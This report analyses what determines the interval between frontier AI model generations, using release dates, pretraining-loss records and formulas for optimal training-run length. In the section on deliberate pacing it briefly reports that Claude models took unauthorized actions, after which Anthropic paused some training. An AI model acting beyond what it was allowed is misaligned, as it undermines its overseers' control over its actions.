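# What determines the interval between frontier AI model generations

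## Model generations and the stages that lead to a release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) compete to build such models. Leading companies release a new model every few weeks or months, with a larger improvement every year or so. The release interval is the time between one release and the next by the same company. Several things could determine it: the arrival of new chips, construction of datacenters and power supply, the pace of research, pressure from rivals, safety testing, or a decision to go slower. Telling these apart requires knowing what happens between the first experiments and customer access, and which steps the next model has to wait for.

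### From experiment to release

Researchers begin work on a new model by training small ones, measuring how the error falls as they add data and computation, and extrapolating that curve, called a scaling law, to a much larger model. In *frontier model*, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood puts this forecast first, before model design, data assembly and the full-scale training run. The forecast covers only overall performance, so nobody knows exactly what the model can do until people have trained and examined it.

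The company also needs accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, and a site with enough power to run them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in a 2025 essay that securing these takes almost no time for a company that rents its chips, about half a year for one that buys tens of thousands of them, and one to three years for one that must build a new datacenter. Much of this work can start long before the company settles the design of the model that will run there.

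The next stage is pretraining, in which the model reads a very large amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The training software compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 podcast interview that this stage can take months on tens of thousands of chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The result is called a base model. Developers evaluate it by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's own figures in November 2026. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT,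 about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the latest models.

A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a product. Staff fine-tune it on examples of good answers, human reviewers score its outputs, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) strengthens the behavior that scores well. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, pretraining and post-training both change the model's weights, while a user's prompt does not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and being honest among the things that reinforcement learning teaches, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A company can therefore post-train one base model several times and sell each result as a new model. Pachocki notes,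 however, that newer algorithms can blur the distinction between the phases.

Testing follows, though in practice some of it starts earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several common kinds of assessment. In one, the developer compares the new model with an older one it had already deemed safe enough to release, checking, for example, whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. Others test for specific capabilities directly. A model that beats all its predecessors cannot pass the comparison, so the models that matter most here probably need the slower direct tests. Amodei's 2024 account also included external audits, often with safety groups in the United States and Britain.

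AI companies use many models internally before, or instead of, selling them. The evaluation group METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, found three unreleased models there, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The reasons for keeping such models internal are partly guesswork. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 may be specialized for internal tasks or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may fear speeding up its competitors.

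Cost is another reason a trained model may go unreleased. In late 2024 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model, and used it to produce training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeats this account and adds prices that make it plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the smaller model can learn most of the larger one's abilities, there is little reason to release the larger one. There were other accounts at the time, as Bloomberg and The Information had reported disappointing results from large training runs at the leading companies.

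The last stage is release, often first to chosen partners and then to all customers. Internal use and release are separate decisions, and a company can hold back a model at either point. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and separately delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test and monitor it further.

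### Three meanings of "generation"

People use the word "generation" for three different things, and the length of the interval depends heavily on which one they count.

The loosest definition of a model generation counts every named release, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are two generations. A stricter definition counts only major version numbers, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. But companies choose version numbers, and a new number need not reflect any particular technical change. When Google moved from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, it at first offered the public only the smallest 2.0 model, Flash. Understanding AI observed at the time that Google had not announced a new large model in more than a year.

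In the technical usage, a new generation means a new base model. These are harder to identify from outside because companies seldom disclose which base model a product uses, but pretraining loss can help. Kaplan's post compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had a loss of 0.902, yet their scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. We would expect near-equal loss if the company had post-trained the same base model again, although two separately trained base models could also have the same loss.

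GPT-4.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its loss was clearly lower, at 0.876, which suggests a better base model, but it scored only 137. GPT-4.5 would count as a new generation and o3 as a refinement if generations were defined by base model, but the reverse would be true if they were defined by what the products could do.

The different counts can also follow different schedules. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next base model, but named releases continued, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 seven weeks later. The reasons base models are a year apart may not help explain why products are seven weeks apart.

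### Cycle time and release interval

Cycle time is the time from the start of work on a model to its release. Much discussion of what "slows down" AI development confuses it with the release interval, which is the time between one release and the next. A car factory may take a day to assemble a car and still finish one every minute, because it works on many cars at once.

Suppose a company's pretraining takes 4 months, post-training 3 and testing 2. It starts a new pretraining run every 4 months, as soon as its cluster (the linked chips it trains on) is free. Its cycle time, counted from the start of pretraining, is 9 months, and its release interval is 4 months. Now suppose testing takes 4 months instead of 2 from model B onward.

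| Model | Pretraining starts (month) | Testing starts (month) | Release with 2-month tests | Release if tests take 4 months from B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 8 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| D | 12 | 19 | 21 | 23 |

The interval between A and B is 6 months. After that it returns to 4 months, even though every model now takes 11 months to make. The longer tests delay B and every later release by two months, so only the interval between A and B gets longer.

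This result assumes that the next pretraining run doesn't have to wait for the previous release or for a new cluster. If a rule or the company's own caution delays the run until the previous model is out, the stages happen one after another and the interval becomes the full 11 months. Every month of extra testing then adds a month to every interval. If instead each generation needs a new, larger cluster, and one arrives every 12 months, the interval is 12 months. Cutting testing back to 2 months would then bring each release forward by two months but leave the interval unchanged.

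The binding constraint is the step or resource where any delay would lengthen the interval. Delays elsewhere are absorbed by slack. When stages overlap, the interval cannot be shorter than the time a stage takes divided by the number of models that stage can handle at once. A single testing team that needs 4 months per model can just keep up with a new model every 4 months. If tests took 6 months, models would queue and the interval would settle at 6 months, but a second team would bring it back to 4. Sharing equipment between stages can also lengthen the interval. If post-training in the example needed the whole cluster for its 3 months, the next pretraining run could begin only in month 7, and the interval would be 7 months.

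Datacenter construction projects can also overlap, so a company can open sites more often than the time it takes to build one. If each site takes two years and the company breaks ground on a new one every eight months, it has three under construction at any time and opens one every eight months. Large datacenters also consist of several buildings that can be built in phases, which is why Epoch AI puts its estimates for them toward the low end. Epoch AI cautions, however, that a developer may want to learn from the early buildings before committing to the later ones, in which case part of the work happens in sequence.

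Financing can also make one model generation wait for the last. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time, the time from planning a model project to deploying the model. On its own, that would lengthen each project but not the interval between generations. But Epoch AI also expects investors to scale up in steps, waiting for the deployed product to show a return before they pay for the next step. If they do, the lead time adds directly to the interval between large steps, though most of it does not if they order the next site before the last one has paid off. Epoch AI concedes that better forecasts of economic returns could let investors commit earlier. It also says that the argument applies to a company's total computing power, and that for a year or two a company can keep enlarging its training runs by giving them a bigger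 share of that total.

### Rival explanations and what each predicts

If hardware is the binding constraint, new base models should follow new chips. A larger model may need more high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packaged with the accelerator) or a bigger scale-up domain (a group of accelerators joined by links so fast that they work as one large chip). Companies that buy the same accelerators should then move to larger base models at about the same time, while a company that designs its own, as Google does, could follow a different schedule. Between chip generations, companies would release many named models but few larger base models.

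Construction and power can delay a training run even when chips are in stock. If they determine the interval between generations, large training runs should begin soon after sites open, and a late grid connection should push back the run planned for that site. Companies building several sites at once should also have shorter intervals than companies building one at a time.

If research sets the pace, the intervals should be irregular, and capability should sometimes jump without a matching jump in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Some evidence fits this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before answering) and reinforcement learning took off. The timing alone does not show that they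 caused the acceleration, and the index measures how fast scores rise, not how often companies release models. METR's findings at Anthropic also fit, since it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration there. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

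Competition mainly affects when a company releases a model it has already built. One would expect companies to launch within days or weeks of a rival, to cut corners when they are behind, and to take their time when they are ahead. Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according to remarks by Amodei reported in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), so a company can lose its lead by waiting a short time. Competition should have much less effect on the interval between base models, except over years, by changing how much companies are willing to spend on chips and sites.

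If testing is lengthening the interval between generations, the gap between the end of training and general release should be growing. But the worked example shows that this gap can grow without lengthening the interval. Testing lengthens the interval only if it runs out of capacity or blocks the start of the next model. Evidence of this would be finished models waiting to be tested, or a rule that the next training run can't start until the last model is approved.

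The remaining factor is deliberate pacing, a term Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses for slowing the advance of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. If companies are pacing themselves, they should be delaying training runs for which they already have the chips and staff. Anthropic did something like this when it paused some training after its models took unauthorized actions and set pretraining researchers to work on safeguards and security, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Mathur reports that it later moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Like the longer tests in the example, a single postponement lengthens one interval and makes later releases later, but leaves the intervals between them unchanged. A standing rule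 can add a delay to every generation. Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, and this wait recurs in every generation to the extent that each model helps to build the next.

Pacing is harder to verify than a late datacenter, which people can photograph. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

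## What release dates and loss records show about the interval

Release dates are public, so outsiders can check them more easily than they can check whether a training run was postponed. The table below lists the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since GPT-3. Dates up to December 2025 come mostly from Epoch AI's list of models it has scored. For 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* gives the months of three large launches. Most of the rest come from two articles in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the second of which reports figures from charts that Anthropic published in December.

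| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (mid-year) | | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (15 Mar) | | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | Claude 1 (Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Gemini 1.0 (Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (17 Dec) | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), "3.6" Sonnet (22 Oct) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (24 May), 2.0 Flash (Dec) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
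| 2026 | GPT-5.5 (Apr), GPT-5.6 (Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov) | Mythos Preview (Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (Aug), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | |

Some of these dates are approximate because Epoch AI often dates the version it tested, which can be later than the launch. Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, for example, but the version on Epoch AI's list dates from February 2024. The 2026 row leaves out small models and a few intermediate ones, and the Google column stops at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's list does.

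### Named releases

Anthropic's intervals between releases stayed between 100 and 133 days from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Over the rest of 2025 they shortened to 87, 75, 55 and 56 days.

OpenAI's releases are harder to count because the company sells more variants, and the median interval depends heavily on which ones are included. On Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's 2025 models have ten separate release dates, with a median gap of 37 days. Counting only the five main models in the table above raises the median to 73 days. On either count, OpenAI released models much more often in 2025 than in 2023, when GPT-4 was its only major new model.

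Sullivan (2026) reports in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days from July to late September, while OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. Sullivan adds that the time between entirely new flagships barely changed at either company, since many launches were cheaper or more specialized versions of an earlier model.

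The dates mostly support this for Anthropic, which was selling two lines of large models by mid-2026. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5. The Fable line had releases in June, August and November. Each line had a release roughly every two to three months, and because the lines alternated, the average interval between releases was about a month. The 26-day figure is also based on only a few launches. The next flagship, Fable 5.2, came 48 days later.

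Even those 48 days do not represent a development cycle. 机器之心 reports that Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went into post-training as one batch, each on a larger base model than the one before. A company that prepares four models together and launches them separately will have short release intervals even if it rarely starts a new batch.

Many of the most dramatic figures combine releases from several companies. 新智元 counts 14 flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 from ten Chinese developers lowers the average to about six days. Neither number is any single company's release interval. If three companies each release a model every six months at evenly staggered times, a new model appears every two months. A fourth company would shorten that interval even if no company released models more often.

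The same caution applies to how long a model stays ahead. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks. These shorter leads are good evidence of closer competition, but not much evidence of how quickly any one developer can produce a successor.

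Headline writers also confuse the release interval with cycle time. 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that US and Chinese companies have averaged 44 days between new models since April 2026, a third of the earlier figure. The headline uses the Chinese term for "development cycle", but 44 days is the time between launches, and the models probably took much longer to make.

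Not every count shows an acceleration. The investor Tunguz finds no trend in the number of models that major companies have released each month since November 2025. He also finds a median of about 3.5 months between large steps, which he defines as gains of at least three points in the best score on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. His sample is short. It also combines companies, so a single developer's large steps are presumably further apart.

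### Major version numbers

Counting only full version numbers gives much longer intervals. OpenAI took about 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 29 months to reach GPT-5 and 13 months to reach GPT-6. Anthropic's intervals lengthened at first. Claude 2 came 4 months after Claude 1, Claude 3 about 8 months later and Claude 4 15 months after that. The first general release in the Claude 5 series, Fable 5, followed after about 13 months. Google took about a year between Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.0 and 11 months between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3.

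The latest interval is close to a year at all three companies. This might reflect something they share, such as yearly chip launches, or just a common view of how often customers expect a new version number.

Under an informal convention at OpenAI, a full step in version number used to mean about 100 times as much training compute, so a half step such as GPT-4.5 meant about 10 times as much. GPT-4.5 fits this convention fairly well, as its pretraining loss was clearly lower than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 does not fit it. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. That would be surprising if OpenAI had pretrained GPT-5 with 100 times as much compute.

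Naming has been inconsistent in other ways too. OpenAI released o1 and o3, two of its largest gains in capability, outside the numbered series. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) records that OpenAI gave the name Sol to the strongest GPT-5.6 model in July 2026. In the GPT-6 series, OpenAI gave that name to a cheaper model below the flagship, Astra. Tracking "Sol" as a product line would therefore mean comparing models with different roles.

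A new model can also keep its old name. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model of the same name, which people later called 3.6. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025. Epoch AI scored the June version about two points above the March one, a bigger gain than OpenAI made between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Counting model names would include the OpenAI update and miss the Google one.

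### Base models

Pretraining loss is the best public evidence of when base models improved. OpenAI's loss record covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

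The next table lists some of these values beside Anthropic's. Loss is comparable only within a company, because each company uses its own test data. The AECI scores are not quite comparable across companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | about 0.99 | |
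| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased | Nov 2026 | 0.732 | |
| Claude 1 | Mar 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude "3.6" Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
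| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Aug 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | Aug 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | Sep 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | Nov 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

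OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after GPT-3.5, then took almost two years to release a clearly better base model, GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 did not start a new line of products, because o3 came out two months later with about the same loss as GPT-4o. According to Zvi, steady improvement began with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier.

After that the intervals became much shorter. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, got a loss of 0.819 and described this as close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. If so, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 between July and November 2026, compared with less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3.

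Anthropic's base models seem to have improved about once a year before 2026. Claude 3 Opus came 11 months after Claude 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed only four months later, but the loss then stayed at 0.279 through two more releases. 机器之心 puts the total fall in loss between mid-2024 and mid-2025 at around 0.012. Since the loss had not fallen by February 2025, most of that drop presumably came with Claude 4 in May, 11 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a named model about every four months.

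### Why releases continued while base models stood still

One reason is that OpenAI gained more from post-training in this period than from a better base model, as the scores of o1 and GPT-4.5 in the table illustrate. Post-training also lets a company start the next model before it has a new base model, so the interval between products can depend on how quickly researchers find improvements worth selling. Smaller models add launches too. For example, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which are faster and cheaper than Astra, came out 19 days after it with some of its advances.

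OpenAI may have kept its base models unchanged for so long because it tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. In this account, the bend in the loss curve reflects a single new base model, codenamed Spud, that arrived around March 2026 and combined two years of delayed research. gw infers from public hints that the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, which would be OpenAI's most recent interval between base models. This is one commenter's reconstruction, but it is a reason not to assume that the steep line is a smooth trend that will continue.

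The pattern persisted in 2026. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's loss fell by only 0.002 while the AECI score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011 and the score rose by 4.8 points. The two improvements look about equally large to a customer, but post-training probably accounts for much more of the first improvement.

Loss can also reveal a better base model in a release that looks like a repackaged flagship. Sullivan uses Opus 5.5 as an example of repackaging because it matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. But Opus 5.5 has a lower pretraining loss than Fable 5.1, so it seems to have had a better base model, and Anthropic used the improvement partly to lower the price.

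### Problems with using loss to count base models

Falls in loss show when a company released a better base model, but they can miss a new base model that has about the same loss as the old one. GPT-4o is probably an example. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers normally settle on a tokenizer before pretraining, so GPT-4o almost certainly had its own base model. Its loss was nearly the same as GPT-4's, so somebody counting generations by falls in loss would have missed it.

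The change of tokenizer also makes the flat stretch harder to interpret. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. If a model's errors on a 1,000-token passage add up to 900, its loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has a loss of 1.0. A better model could therefore appear no better. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for the switch. Measuring error per byte of text would remove the problem, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested that companies may need to do this to compare their models.

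If the correction is missing, OpenAI's base models improved more between 2023 and 2024 than the chart shows. The omission would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the company changed tokenizers again.

Zvi reports a broader doubt from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the whole curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Zvi thinks this is unlikely, but possible partly because the held-out sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The sample is also all code, so a company could lower this loss by adding more or better code to its training data without improving as much on other text. Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, which makes a pure artifact less likely, though Anthropic could have shifted toward code at the same time.

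A further difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perfect prediction is impossible. OpenAI expects that as models approach this floor, loss will fall more slowly, but each small reduction will bring a larger gain in intelligence. Equal reductions in loss therefore don't produce equal gains in capability, and a fixed threshold for a new generation would become less suitable over time. The same problem affects proposals to use loss as a limit on development.

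### The speed of capability growth

A short interval means little if each release is only slightly better than the last. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which helps measure the size of these improvements, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI points out that the index began rising faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024.

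In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. At 14 points a year, a company that releases a model every two months would gain about 2.3 points each time, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical score. GPT-5.1 scored 0.25 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 scored about 2 points above GPT-5, but the uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157. GPT-5 scored 24 points above the original GPT-4. Major versions are easy to tell apart on this index, but consecutive releases often are not.

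More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. If a company improves its models steadily but releases them only in December, the public record shows no progress for eleven months. Monthly releases would reveal the same progress sooner. To check for this effect, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drew straight lines between successive record scores, so that a cluster of launches would not count as extra progress, and still found an acceleration.

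That report compared eight possible growth curves on four measures, and judged each curve by how well it predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed an acceleration. The best fit was two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, with a sudden jump between them and growth two to three times as fast after the jump. The dates may differ, with April given for a change that arrived in September, because a single line that bends once has to start rising before a sudden jump to pass near the points on both sides.

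The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically, so progress on other work may have sped up less.

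The 2024 acceleration may also not have been industry-wide. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that the 2024 change came only from OpenAI. Anthropic's growth roughly doubled only in late 2025. If this analysis is right, each company sped up once, but the combined record can look like repeated acceleration because the best score came to be set by whichever company was growing faster. The blogger suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

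Neither of these changes matches the release intervals well. OpenAI's capability growth sped up in 2024, well before its base models began to improve quickly. Anthropic's release intervals had fallen from about four months to about two by autumn 2025, just before its capability growth sped up.

### Unreleased models and the question of cause

A release date records when customers got a model, which can be months after the company had it. Anthropic's unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2 three months later. Fable 5.2 may be that base model with further post-training, or Anthropic may have trained two similar base models. Either way, Anthropic had a base model of that quality well before customers did. The three unreleased models are one to two months apart, while Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are about three months apart, so public dates alone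 would make Anthropic's progress seem slower than it was.

Holding a model back can also change its release date, even if the speed of development stays the same. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June. The limited release, Mythos Preview, came in April. The model could therefore be dated to February (when it existed), April (limited release) or June (general release). The choice changes the intervals before and after the model by up to four months.

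Release dates also tend to cluster. In July 2026, four companies released Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 within eight days. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on September 22, one day after a new Grok model came out. These dates fit three explanations. Companies may be responding to each other. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies time releases to protect market share, win business customers and influence investors' expectations. With this many launches in a year, some will also coincide by chance. And companies that receive similar chips at similar times might finish their models together.

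## Formal models of how long to train and when to start

A company must decide when to start pretraining and how long to run it, and both choices affect when the next base model is ready. Waiting gives the company more cost-effective chips and better training methods, but leaves less time to train. Researchers have turned this trade-off into a formula for the best length of a training run.

### The basic trade-off

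Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who must finish a model by a deadline T and has a fixed sum to spend on chips. The developer buys the chips at time S and trains on them until T. If H(S) is the computing speed that a dollar buys at time S, the total training compute per dollar is speed multiplied by time:

F = H(S) × (T − S)

Suppose H grows exponentially at a rate g. A short delay then raises the speed by g times the length of the delay, but it also uses up part of the remaining training time. Setting the derivative of F with respect to S to zero shows where the gain and the loss balance:

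T − S = 1/g

A developer with more time before the deadline than the best run length should wait, and one with less should start immediately. Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years for the cost-effectiveness of chips, which makes the growth rate g about 0.281 a year and the best run length about 3.55 years.

The next table applies the formula to shorter and longer runs that end on the same deadline.

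| Run length | Compute per dollar, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 18% |
| 1 year | 58% |
| 2 years | 87% |
| 3.55 years | 100% |
| 5 years | 94% |

A run of half the optimal length still delivers 82% of the maximum compute, whatever the value of g, so a modest reason to prefer a shorter run can outweigh the lost compute.

The same result holds without a deadline. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) examines how to finish a computation of fixed size as early as possible, assuming that the computing speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. The best run again lasts 1/g, which is 26 months at that rate. A job that would take 41.2 months on a current machine finishes about three months earlier if its owner waits a year, buys a faster machine and runs the job for 26 months. But any job that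 takes less than 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if it starts right away.

### Rising budgets and better algorithms

A developer who waits may also have more money to spend and better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less training compute. When several things improve exponentially, the best run length is one divided by the sum of their growth rates. Sevilla and colleagues worked out the following cases.

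| What improves over time | Combined growth rate | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets, with new chips added during the run | | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during the run | | 10.2 months |

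The figure for budgets comes from the growth of training compute, which had doubled about every 6.3 months. Better chips explained only a small part of that growth, so most of it must have come from higher spending. For algorithms, they used an estimate that efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They considered this the most uncertain input, partly because it came from image recognition rather than language models.

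The figure of 2.5 months that people sometimes quote for the case in which all three improve came from a calculation error. Sevilla and colleagues corrected it to 6.5 months in June 2023, but the old number remains in the article's conclusion.

The last two rows of the table drop the assumption that a developer must keep the same chips throughout a run. Training software regularly saves the state of a run, so a developer can stop, install more chips and continue. If the developer can spend new money as it arrives, it doesn't need to delay the start until its budget is larger. Rising budgets then no longer affect the best length of a run, which returns to 3.6 years.

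Algorithms are harder to replace partway through a run, so the last case, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, assumes that the developer can add chips but must keep the algorithms chosen at the start. Rising budgets then matter again, because a growing cluster does most of its computation toward the end of the run. Starting early adds little compute but commits all of that later computation to older algorithms.

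OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, for about ten months and kept changing its design during the run. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch with the final design. With only about 20% as much training, the new version won 98% of its games against the original. This suggests that repeatedly modifying a model during training can be much less efficient than starting fresh, although the developers needed the long run to learn what the final design should be.

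### Faster algorithmic progress

In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer estimates. It assumed that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year instead of 1.7, and that the cost-effectiveness of chips improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. Since the formula uses continuous growth rates, the result is 1/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) years, or 8.6 months, down from almost 15. The 90% confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

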